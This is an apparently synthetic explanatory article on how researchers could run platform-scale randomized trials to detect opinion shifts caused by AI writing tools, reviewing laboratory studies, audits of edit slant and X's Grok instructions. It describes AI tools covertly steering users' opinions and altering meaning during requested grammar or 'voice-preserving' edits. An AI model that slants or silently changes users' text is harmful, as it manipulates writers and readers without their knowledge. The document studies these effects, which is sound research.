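# Designing platform-scale experiments to detect persuasion by AI writing tools

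## What the experiment would have to find out

An AI writing tool is software that uses a language model to complete, draft or rewrite a person's text inside the program or site where they write. Email services, word processors and social networks offer such tools. Laboratory studies have found that a slanted tool, one that consistently moves text towards one side of an issue, can shift the opinions of people who write with it. Nobody has tested whether this happens among the general public. Testing it would take a randomized experiment on a working platform, and its designers would first have to decide what might change and in whom.

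*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who leans mildly in favour of AI in schools and drafts a post that says "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The user clicks "Improve my post", and a language model returns a version that opens "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning" and later refers to revolutionizing education. The new version is livelier, so the user accepts and publishes it. The example is hypothetical, but LinkedIn had such a button for more than two years. It replaced the tool at the end of July 2026 with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*.

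In this case, the text takes a stronger position than the one the user typed, so the expressed opinion has changed. What the user believes, called the held opinion, may not have changed at all. Researchers usually measure held opinion with a survey taken away from the tool, since a post that a model has rewritten is poor evidence of what its author thinks.

### The writer, the readers and the network

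The effect on the writer is a change in held opinion. A user who puts their name to the stronger sentence may come to believe it, or may soon forget it. People do seem ready to adopt such text as their own. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs on political propositions and were then given AI versions to edit until the text reflected their opinion. They changed the AI text only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. In about half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI text may have expressed a view the writer already had, or it may have changed the writer's view. To tell which happened, an experiment would have to measure held opinion later and include a comparison group who never saw the AI text.

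The post can affect readers even if the tool hasn't changed the writer's mind. If it makes a mild supporter of AI in schools sound enthusiastic, someone scrolling past may warm to the idea or overestimate how keen other people are on it. In a separate experiment by Röttger and colleagues, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions from 0 to 100 before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-written paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further than human-written ones. The same tool can also affect writers and readers differently. *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), an experiment with 680 Americans on a simulated discussion site, found that people with AI help wrote more, but readers' reactions to their posts were in some respects worse. It studied the experience of using the site rather than political opinion, but it measured the effects on writers and readers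 separately, as a trial on opinion would also have to do.

The experiment would also have to find out whether the tool shifts opinion across the whole network, including among people who never used it or read a post written with it. The effect could reach them because readers write posts too, and other people read those. In a mathematical model by Tsirtsis and colleagues, each person repeatedly averages their own starting view with the views they see around them, while an AI system alters the views on display. The system acts like one extra neighbour, connected to everybody, whose opinion never changes. Average opinion in the model can shift by much more than the edit to any one post. This result comes from equations and simulations, and in real networks the effect may be weaker or drowned out by other influences.

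The network effect is not simply the sum of the other two. If a tool strengthens whatever each user says, enthusiasts sound keener and sceptics more hostile, so the average stance of their posts can stay the same while the spread grows. A tool slanted in favour of AI in schools would strengthen the enthusiasts' posts and soften the sceptics', which moves the average. The post in the example could have come from either tool. To tell which one the user had, researchers would have to check what the same button does to a sceptic's draft.

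### The tools and who uses them

Inline completion suggests the next few words as a person types, and the person can accept them with a keystroke. A full-draft tool writes the whole message from a short instruction. A rewriting tool polishes, shortens or "improves" existing text. One product often does several of these jobs. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, describes two writing features in Gmail, which has 3 billion users. Help Me Write drafts emails from scratch or polishes them, and Suggested Replies offers whole answers at a click. Google made both free to everyone, starting in the United States.

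The important difference for an experiment is how much of the position the person has supplied before the model writes anything. Someone who asks for a full draft may let the tool choose the reasons, whereas someone who asks for a rewrite has at least committed to a view. Röttger and colleagues varied this and measured how far readers' impressions of the writer shifted, on average, across twenty 100-point scales. The shift was 10.5 points when the model received only a number for how far the writer agreed with a proposition, and 4.8 points when it received a full paragraph to rewrite. Even proofreading may not be neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that models changed the meaning of student essays when asked only to correct the grammar.

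In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April survey of 1,082 adult US citizens, 16% used AI to help them write at least once a week and 54% never did, with a margin of error of 3.9 points. Among those who did use it, 45% had reworded particular sentences, 38% had used it to write parts of a document or message, and 14% had sent entire AI-written texts without editing them. Rewriting looks like the most common writing task in chatbots as well. In a summary of research on ChatGPT, United Nations University reported that two-thirds of writing requests concern the user's own text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship in over a third of sampled webpages published since ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

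The YouGov question does not separate tools inside a site from chatbots in another window. LinkedIn's chief executive said in 2025 that few members were using its writing tool (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn’s AI Writing Tool Isn’t as ‘Popular’ as the CEO Thought*). Yet the detection company Pangram, whose figures Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. Presumably many people write in a chatbot and paste the text into the site, so a platform that removes its own tool for some users does not stop them from using AI.

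### Why a lottery has to decide who gets the tool

A simple comparison of people who use AI with people who don't can't separate the tool's effect on opinions from differences in who chooses to use it. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored nearly a million LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing, then compared the highest-scoring fifth of authors with the lowest-scoring fifth. The heavy users wrote longer posts and posted more often. They wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts, against 5.9% for the light users. If the two groups also held different opinions, that difference could have existed before the heavy users took up AI.

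Following the same authors over time helps, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. Authors whose AI scores rose between the first and second half of the study got 5.6% more engagement per post. They may also have changed jobs or started trying harder.

Random assignment removes the problem because who gets the tool no longer depends on a person's politics, profession or liking for writing. With enough people, the two groups are alike on average in all of these, and in everything nobody thought to measure. The people without the tool are the control group, and their results show what would have happened anyway. If a scandal about AI in schools breaks halfway through the study, both groups hear about it, so it doesn't create a difference between them. The difference that remains is the effect of the tool plus chance differences in who was assigned to each group.

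Suppose a platform gives an "Improve my post" button to 1,000 randomly chosen users and withholds it from another 1,000. A month later, all 2,000 users rate their support for AI in schools from 0 to 100. The control group averages 50 and the button group averages 51.

Whether a one-point difference between the groups is large depends on how much people's answers vary to begin with. The standard deviation measures this spread. It is roughly the typical distance between one person's answer and the average (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). If the standard deviation is 25 points, a one-point difference is 1/25 of it, which researchers write as 0.04 s.d. This conversion lets them compare the result with one from a survey that used a seven-point scale.

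A different draw would have given a somewhat different answer. The typical size of this chance variation, the standard error, is 25 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or about 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from −1.2 to 3.2 points. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. This interval contains zero, so the finding is a null result, meaning the data are consistent with the button having no effect. But they are also consistent with an effect of 3 points, so it would be wrong to conclude that the button does nothing. With 20,000 people in each group, the same one-point difference would have an interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, which excludes zero.

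If only 200 of the 1,000 people with the button ever pressed it, the one-point difference is still an average over all 1,000, including the 800 who ignored it. The intention-to-treat effect is this average difference between the groups as the lottery made them, whether or not people used the button. Comparing only the 200 with the control group would bring back the self-selection problem that the lottery solved, because those 200 chose to press the button.

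A better way to estimate the effect on users is to assume that the button did nothing to the people who ignored it. An average effect of one point across 1,000 people then means an average of five points among the 200 who pressed it. This is the complier effect, and its confidence interval is also five times as wide, from about −6 to 16. The assumption is hard to meet on a social network, where people who never press the button still read posts by people who did.

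The people who rely on a writing tool can easily differ from the people who were assigned it, as one trial shows. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and randomly assigned 55 of them to have a language model and 45 to work without one. Twelve of the 55 refused to let the model generate their essay at all. The study reports a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question, but that figure concerns the people who chose to rely on the model heavily. People with no firm view about money and happiness may be more likely to hand the essay over, so some of that neutrality could have been there from the start. An intention-to-treat comparison would compare all 55 with all 45, regardless of how much they used the model.

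### From the laboratory to the platform

If a laboratory finds that a slanted tool moves its users by five points, we can't assume it would move everyone who has the tool by that much, partly because not everyone will use it. In the example, a five-point effect on users came to one point across everyone who had the button. In the laboratory, the experimenter can show every participant suggestions on a political question from a model instructed to take a side. On a platform, most people may never click, and those who do are mostly writing about something else. Even people who ask for help don't always accept it. Fortune (2026) reported internal Google figures showing that 70% of business users of Help Me Write took the suggestion. Those users had asked for help with work documents and emails, which are quite different from a post about gun control. People may also read more carefully before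 they publish to colleagues under their own name, a possibility Röttger et al. raise about their own results.

A survey at the end of a laboratory session measures opinion minutes after the writing, so it can't show whether the shift fades within days or builds up over months of small edits. Multiplying the laboratory effect by the number of users also ignores any influence those users have on their readers. The result could therefore be far too high or, if the network amplifies the changes, too low. I expect it is more likely to be too high for the effect on writers, but that is a guess about take-up rather than a finding.

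The closest precedents are the large randomized experiments on social media feeds, such as those that academics and Meta ran on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Researchers testing writing tools would use the same kind of site and ask users similar survey questions. They would also be looking for similarly small effects, because any one platform feature is only one of many influences on a person's politics.

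Unlike a feed experiment, which changes what people read, an experiment with a writing tool changes what they write, and their posts then appear in other people's feeds. If the experiment randomly assigns the tool to individual users across the network, people with and without it will read much the same mixture of posts, including some written with the tool. If those posts persuade readers, they will persuade both groups about equally, so comparing the groups won't reveal the effect. Such a trial could measure the tool's effect on writers quite well but completely miss its effects on readers and on the network.

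The tool also makes users' posts a poor measure of their beliefs. In a feed experiment, researchers can treat a user's posts as some indication of what the user has come to think. But a writing tool would change the posts in the button group even if no user's beliefs changed.

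## How slanted suggestions move writers' opinions in the laboratory

A slanted tool can change what people write without changing what they believe, so a laboratory study has to measure the text and the belief separately. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues were the first to measure both on a public issue, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They recruited 1,506 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, and showed them a mock-up of a Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. Each participant wrote a reply of at least five sentences.

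The researchers randomly assigned 508 people to a tool that favoured social media, 491 to one that criticized it and 507 to no tool. About a second and a half after a writer with a tool stopped typing, a suggestion began to appear at the cursor in grey, letter by letter. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for another or carry on typing.

Both tools ran on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. Before the participant's draft reached the model, the software added a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When a participant argued firmly for the other side, the model followed the participant instead of the instruction. The researchers then had the software insert a further instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, which mostly worked. Judges labelled a sample of the suggestions and found that 86% of the complete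 sentences supported the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that finished a sentence the participant had begun.

### Text moved further than belief

Five hundred paid judges also labelled the sentences in the posts. In the control group, 28% of sentences argued that social media was good for society and 38% that it was bad. Writers given a tool that favoured either view were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for that view. On a scale from −1 to 1, each tool moved the average post by 0.29 points, or about 0.5 standard deviations, towards the view it favoured.

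Participants then answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable tool. The favourable tool shifted participants' opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical tool shifted them by 0.19 in the opposite direction. These shifts were about 40% as large as those in the posts, so using the posts to measure belief would have overstated the effect more than twofold.

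Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose views matched it, 10% said the suggestions were not reasonable and balanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. More than half of those who disagreed still called the suggestions balanced. Only about a third of the participants who agreed with the slant, and a fifth of those who didn't, thought the tool had inspired or changed their argument.

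These splits by prior opinion are less reliable than the comparisons between whole groups. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions beforehand, because stating a view might have committed people to it. They asked participants afterwards what they had thought before the task, and those answers shifted by 0.14 s.d. depending on the tool. So some people whose opinions the tool had changed were probably recorded as having agreed with it all along.

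### Testing, the death penalty and a list of arguments

The 2023 study tested only one topic in one session, which left many questions unanswered. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total. Four of the six researchers had worked on the 2023 study, so this is a follow-up by much the same team rather than an independent replication.

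In an experiment reported in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. A second group had a GPT-3.5 autocomplete tool that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and a third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without the tool. The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the control group on a five-point scale. If the answers had a standard deviation of a little over one point, as is common on such scales, the shift was around 0.4 s.d., roughly double that in the social media study.

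The list of arguments moved people less than the autocomplete did. If the autocomplete had worked only by giving people points they hadn't thought of, a list of the same points should have moved them about as much.

The comparison isn't quite even, though, because the autocomplete group may have taken in more of the arguments. A reader can skim a list, whereas a suggestion at the cursor appears just when the writer is looking for something to say and is fitted to the sentence they are writing. Still, the result shows that giving people the arguments beforehand doesn't reproduce the effect of writing with the tool.

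The other experiment, with 1,097 participants, supplied the missing baseline by asking for people's opinions weeks before the writing task, so their answers were unlikely to be fresh in their minds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The tool ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant types "In my view," and the tool continues that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. People with the tool moved from their earlier opinion towards the position it suggested, while the control group didn't move. About three-quarters of the people with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced.

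This improves on the 2023 result. Many Americans have entrenched views on the death penalty, whereas social media was chosen as the earlier subject because few people have entrenched views on it. Each person's earlier answer is also on record, so measuring the shift no longer depends on comparing groups at a single moment.

The researchers expected that telling people about the bias in the suggestions would protect them. They warned some participants before the writing task and debriefed others straight afterwards, as Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, described in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift in participants' opinions.

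### How writing could change a mind

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new information explained their result, partly because the posts favored the tool's view from the first sentence instead of shifting toward it as the arguments accumulated. This isn't very strong evidence, because the first sentence could already contain suggested words that people had accepted, and their accepting those words doesn't show what persuaded them. The list of arguments in the testing experiment is a better reason for doubt, with the reservation above.

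The researchers also considered whether people went along with the tool out of deference. Participants rated it highly, and even among those whose views it contradicted, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise. But participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to please it.

The remaining three explanations all depend on the act of writing. Under self-perception theory, people work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, so someone who has just written three sentences in favour of testing concludes that they must be fairly keen on it. This effect should be strongest for people who had no firm view to begin with. Under cognitive dissonance theory, people who have written something they don't believe find the mismatch unpleasant, and the easiest way to remove it is to adjust the belief. Biased scanning is the simplest explanation. Writing one side of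 a case brings that side's arguments to mind, and people are still thinking of them when they answer the survey question. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart.

Psychologists have studied the effect of one-sided writing for decades without AI, usually by asking students to argue for something they oppose. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel they chose to write the essay will change their minds more than people who were told to, because an instruction gives the writer an excuse. The older studies supported this, but their samples were tiny. One well-known experiment from 1983 had ten people in each group and found an implausibly large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

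Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated that experiment with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. Choice made no significant difference, but people who wrote against their own view ended up with different attitudes from people who wrote a neutral essay. In comments published by the Association for Psychological Science in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers interpreted this second finding as some support for dissonance theory. Self-perception and biased scanning explain it just as well, however, and the prediction that distinguishes dissonance theory, that choice would matter, failed. The finding is relevant to writing tools because it shows that one-sided writing can move reported attitudes without a language model.

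Dissonance also seems a poor fit for how people use autocomplete. The students in those experiments had to argue against their own views, whereas people using a writing tool can ignore any suggestion they dislike. In the 2023 data, people accepted more from a tool whose suggestions matched their view.

### What writers were doing when the text appeared

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with one of the slanted tools. Immediately afterwards, they played each person a recording of their session and asked what they had been thinking at particular moments.

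Most participants described the same sequence, which Bhat and colleagues call reactive writing. When they paused to think, a suggestion appeared and they read it instead. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. They then considered whether they agreed with it, which is much easier than deciding what to say next. If they agreed, or merely didn't object, they tended to keep it. Finally, they adjusted the wording or added an example from their own life. One participant had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong".

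Most edits left the suggested idea in place. In the British study by Röttger and colleagues, most changes to AI paragraphs were also minor. Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. One participant who disliked the tool's positive slant on social media ended up arguing against its points, and so wrote about the subjects in its suggestions.

To see whether this held beyond 19 people, Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 logged writing sessions. The sessions came from the 2023 experiment, with incomplete and extreme records removed, so they help to explain its result but can't confirm it. People with a tool took about 31% of their text from it but finished only around 7.5% sooner. They apparently used much of the time saved on typing to read suggestions.

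The researchers then sorted the suggestions and essays into 20 topics. Writers who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds when text accepted from the tool was excluded. These figures may overstate the suggestions' influence because the model was continuing the writer's text. Someone who had already started writing about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness, so the odds would rise even if the suggestions had no influence. Comparing the randomly assigned tools avoids this problem. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical tool's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' text, and these users devoted more of their essays to the topic than the control group did.

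So a tool may shift opinion mainly through which considerations it raises. Each suggestion can be true, and the writer can sincerely agree with it, even when the suggestions as a whole favor one side. This fits biased scanning best, though self-perception could also contribute. We can't identify the mechanism from the interviews, because people are often unaware of what has influenced them, and most of these participants felt fully in control.

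### Why the warnings may have failed

Warnings do make chatbots less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their minds on a political question. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in attitudes by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 59%). Also telling people which side the model would take made no significant further difference. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), short messages suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against the participant's party reduced its success in correcting beliefs by 28%.

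A chatbot's arguments are not the user's own, so a suspicious user has something to resist. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the model also argued against the participant's initial opinion, unless that opinion was near the middle of the scale. Autocomplete suggestions often match the writer's opinion, and people were much worse at spotting the slant when they did. Writers who have heard that the tool is biased may respond by rejecting suggestions they disagree with. The people Bhat and colleagues interviewed already did this, and it didn't help with suggestions that were one-sided but true.

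The warning may also have had an effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Suppose the 1,097 participants were split evenly between no tool, the tool alone, the tool with a warning and the tool with a debriefing, or about 274 in each group. The standard error of a difference between two groups is √(2/274), or about 0.085 s.d., and the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.17 s.d. either side. If the tool moves people by 0.3 s.d. and a warning halves that, the difference is 0.15 s.d., which such an experiment would often miss. Having each person's earlier opinion makes the estimate more precise, perhaps considerably. Williams-Ceci also told Dolan that neither measure "made any dent" in the shift, which suggests the estimates were close to zero. It seems safe to conclude that the warnings didn't remove the effect, but it is less certain that they did nothing to reduce it.

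Wording could also matter. One message resembled the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, according to Science News. Such a notice prepares people for false statements but does little to prepare them for selective ones. Williams-Ceci has said that a warning might need to appear alongside each suggestion, while the person is deciding what to do with it.

The failed debriefing is the bigger problem for a field trial. Researchers who deliberately expose people to a slanted tool usually plan to debrief them afterwards, but they can't assume that this will reverse any change in opinion.

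### Slant, help and the people who accepted nothing

Compared with people who have no tool, people with a slanted tool get both the slant and help with writing. The help might affect opinions by itself. For instance, fluent sentences could make any argument feel stronger, or people might think less when the words come easily.

The effect of the slant can largely be separated from the effect of getting help, because the 2023 study had tools slanted in opposite directions. If help moves everybody's opinion by *h*, and slant moves it by *s* in the tool's direction, then the favourable tool gives *h* + *s* = 0.22 and the critical tool gives *h* − *s* = −0.19, so *s* = 0.205 and *h* = 0.015. Nearly all of the shift therefore came from the slant, provided that help works the same way in both groups.

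The testing experiment had a tool for only one side, so this calculation can't be done for it. Its list of arguments can't make up for that, because the people who read the list wrote without help. None of these experiments included a balanced tool. Even where *h* can be calculated, it is only an average, so it could be zero even if help made moderate people more moderate and everyone else more extreme.

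Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) show in *Contaminated Collaboration* why a balanced tool is worth including. They asked 123 students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate, using biographies that were identical apart from the name and pronouns. Some students wrote without AI, some had a chatbot instructed to consider only experience and skills, and some had one instructed to favour stereotypical careers. The share of sentences about achievement and independence was higher in plans for men than in plans for women, by 12 percentage points when students wrote alone, 3 points with the neutral chatbot and 24 points with the biased one.

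The biased chatbot widened the gap by about 12 points compared with no tool, and by 21 compared with the neutral chatbot. The choice of comparison nearly doubled the apparent effect of the slant, though the groups were small and the study examined text rather than belief. The neutral chatbot had also been carefully instructed to be neutral, which an ordinary product may not be.

In the newer research, Dolan reports that attitudes shifted even among people who never accepted a suggestion, who made up roughly 30% of those with the tool in the testing experiment. Williams-Ceci put it slightly differently, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". An average that includes these people could be well above zero even if none of them had changed their attitudes.

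If the people who accepted no suggestions did move as a group, it is hard to say by how much, because that group formed by choice, not by random assignment. The control group never saw the tool, so there is no way to identify which of its members would have refused the suggestions too. The bias could go either way. Opponents of testing probably refused more of the pro-testing suggestions, which would make the shift among refusers look too small. Confident writers may also have refused more, and if they had done well in tests and approved of them, the shift would look too large. Knowing people's earlier opinions, as in the four-issue experiment, improves the comparison but doesn't make it random. A cleaner test would randomly give some people suggestions that they can read but can't insert.

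Estimating the complier effect in a field trial requires assuming that the tool had no effect on people who didn't use it. If merely reading autocomplete's grey text changes people's opinions, that assumption is wrong, and the estimate will overstate the effect on those who accept the suggestions.

Payment raises a similar difficulty. Participants in the 2023 study earned $1.50 for a task that took six minutes on average, which gave them a reason to accept suggestions and finish quickly. Posts by those who wrote for less than 160 seconds leaned towards the tool's slant by 0.38 points on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 points for those who took four to six minutes. But accepting suggestions also saves time, so the quick writers were fast partly because they relied on the tool. Haste can't explain the whole effect, since the slower writers' posts also shifted. Participants also wrote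 63% of their sentences without any help from the model, and a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions.

### What a field trial has to add

The researchers deliberately slanted the tools in these experiments, about as strongly as they could. Ordinary tools can be slanted unintentionally, but rarely this much. In the 2023 study, among the complete sentences that the tools suggested, the share supporting the intended side exceeded the share opposing it by at least 80 percentage points. (The gap was narrower when the model was finishing a sentence that the writer had begun.) A tool that favoured one side in 55 of 100 suggestions and the other in 45 would have a gap of 10 points. As a rough illustration, if the effect shrinks in proportion to the gap, 0.2 s.d. becomes 0.025 s.d., and if only one person in five uses the tool, the average effect across everyone who has it is 0.005 s.d.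 Nobody knows whether the effect shrinks this way, and a mild slant might have a larger effect than this calculation gives because even fewer people would notice it. Still, the laboratory figure is the wrong one to use when deciding how many people a field trial needs.

People who choose their own subjects seldom write about politics, which would probably shrink the average effect further. But repeated use could increase it. Each participant used the tool once, for a few minutes, whereas someone with autocomplete in their email may see it every day for years. Two of the people Bhat and colleagues interviewed read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing tab without reading to the end. If that happens within a single short post, reliance could grow a good deal over a month. Three others found the tool irritating throughout. On a real platform they would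 probably switch it off, so the slanted suggestions would mainly reach people who like the tool.

The biggest gap in the evidence is how long the shift lasts, because participants took the surveys in the same session as the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the change was "likely transient". The effect may fade as soon as people start thinking about something else if biased scanning is the main mechanism, but it could last longer if people have come to see themselves as supporters of testing. A field trial could measure opinions before anyone gets the tool, as Williams-Ceci and colleagues did, then again while people are using it and some weeks after it is removed.

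## How ordinary tools change what gets published

The laboratory tools followed hidden instructions to take a side. A company that adds an "Improve my post" button normally gives the model no such instruction, and may tell it to keep the user's meaning. If the edits don't change the positions that posts take, a field trial of the button has no persuasion to detect, because neither writers nor readers see slanted text. So researchers first need to know whether ordinary tools shift the position of a text, and in which direction.

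### Scoring a post before and after editing

Researchers can find this out by giving the same tool drafts from both sides of an issue. Tsirtsis and colleagues did this with human-written texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and school uniforms. The texts were single sentences from the web and posts from Twitter (now X). Earlier researchers had labelled each text as for or against. Nine language models drafted posts from the web sentences and improved the Twitter posts. Eight were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Every model had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. The requests were ordinary, such as "Make the following post more engaging".

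To measure a shift, the researchers scored each text's position on its topic from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). They used embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, they averaged the lists for human texts in favour, did the same for those against, and scored each new text by how close its list was to each average. They combined the scores from five models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. The combined score put about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences on the same side as the human labels.

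The score reflects the software's confidence about which side a text takes, which isn't quite the same as how strongly the text argues. One Twitter user told Hillary Clinton to stop emailing but promised to vote for her anyway. That post scored 0.72, and a cheerier AI version with the same promise scored 0.98. The AI version may just be easier to classify.

Comparing edits to posts on both sides largely deals with this problem. Suppose editing moves a supporter's post from 0.70 to 0.80 and an opponent's from 0.30 to 0.20. The shifts of +0.10 and −0.10 average zero, so the tool has made both positions clearer or stronger but has no slant. If the opponent's post moves from 0.30 to 0.36 instead, the average shift is +0.08 and the tool is slanted towards the supporter's side.

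The calculation also has to account for repeated edits of the same post. Each post had up to 15 edited versions, from three wordings of the request and five responses to each, and these are weaker evidence than one version each of 15 posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates a separate offset for each post and each wording, along with a term for the side the post originally took. The intercept is the average shift after accounting for these effects.

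### Which way the edits leaned

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted the Twitter posts on all six topics by more than chance would explain. It made the posts more favourable to abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism. The other models mostly shifted text in similar directions, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift.

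These averages exclude edits that reversed a post's position, because the researchers reasoned that users wouldn't publish them. The researchers counted those reversals separately, and the direction of the shift is easy to see in that count.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against to in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
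| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Some of these flips must be scoring errors, but errors that were equally common in both directions couldn't produce 61% one way and 0.4% the other. Others are plainly real. For example, one model rewrote a sarcastic post about cracking summer ice, with a tag calling climate change a hoax, as a sincere warning tagged #ClimateAction. GPT-5.6 Luna flipped far fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, so better models may make fewer gross mistakes, but it still leaned the same way on the first four topics in the table.

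A liberal slant would fit the results on gun control and the death penalty, but not the one on Donald Trump, since Gemma's edits favoured both Trump and Clinton. Part of the shift may come from a generally more positive tone, which turns lukewarm support into enthusiasm and softens criticism. That could also explain the result on atheism, because posts against atheism are often expressions of faith, which a more positive rewrite makes more devout. This is a guess, but a trial would need to check it, because a tool that makes everything sound more positive would favour whichever side is proposing something.

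The researchers also asked each model for a statement on each topic and scored the answers. The models' stated opinions had a correlation of 0.41 with the slant of their edits, so they account for only about a sixth of the variation in slant. Atheism was the clearest mismatch, as the models spoke well of it but tended to edit posts against it. A company therefore can't rule out slant in its writing tool by asking the underlying model for its opinions.

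This test involved no people, so it doesn't show whether human readers would notice the changes. Röttger and colleagues did use human readers, who judged the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. That measures the strength of the views rather than their direction, but it confirms that people can see the changes. In a further experiment aimed at preventing them, adding a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to be closest to the writer's stance reduced it to 3.4. But writers then preferred the AI text to their own only 49% of the time, down from 59%, so a company that removed the distortion might have a less popular tool.

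### One line in X's instructions

Slant can also come from the instructions a platform writes for its model. X's "Explain this post" feature uses the AI model Grok to add context to other people's posts. It isn't a writing tool, but X publishes the feature's instructions, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could run and change them.

The researchers ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through Grok five times each. Grok returned three claims about the post on each run, and another model labeled the resulting 1,170 claims. Grok's claims supported the post 35% of the time for pro-choice posts and most of the time for pro-life posts. After accounting for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated the gap at 24 percentage points, with an interval from 9 to 38.

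The instructions contained four guidelines, and the researchers removed each in turn. The third was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" ("based" is internet slang for boldly unconcerned with what others think). Including it widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the gap could have been due to chance.

The audit covered one topic, used posts from 2016, and relied on a model's labels. Even so, nobody could have predicted the tilt by reading the guideline, which never mentions abortion. Anyone running a trial would have to test the tool's output on each topic, and again whenever the company edited the instructions.

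### What a grammar check can change

Asking a model to improve an essay's grammar should be the safest kind of request, because it gives the model no reason to change the argument. Abdulhai and colleagues tested this on 86 essays for or against self-driving cars. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised them after an expert commented on them. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models so they could compare each model's revision with the student's.

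They compared the versions using embeddings. The students' revisions were small and went in different directions. The models' revisions were larger and moved the essays in much the same direction, into a region of the embedding space where no student's essay had been. Requests for grammar corrections or minimal edits still produced shifts, though smaller ones than requests to expand the essay.

Embeddings reflect style as well as meaning, and the models changed the style, cutting pronouns by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits. The distance between embeddings therefore doesn't prove on its own that an opinion changed, and the individual examples are more convincing. One student thought America perhaps wasn't ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the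 benefits" but kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed.

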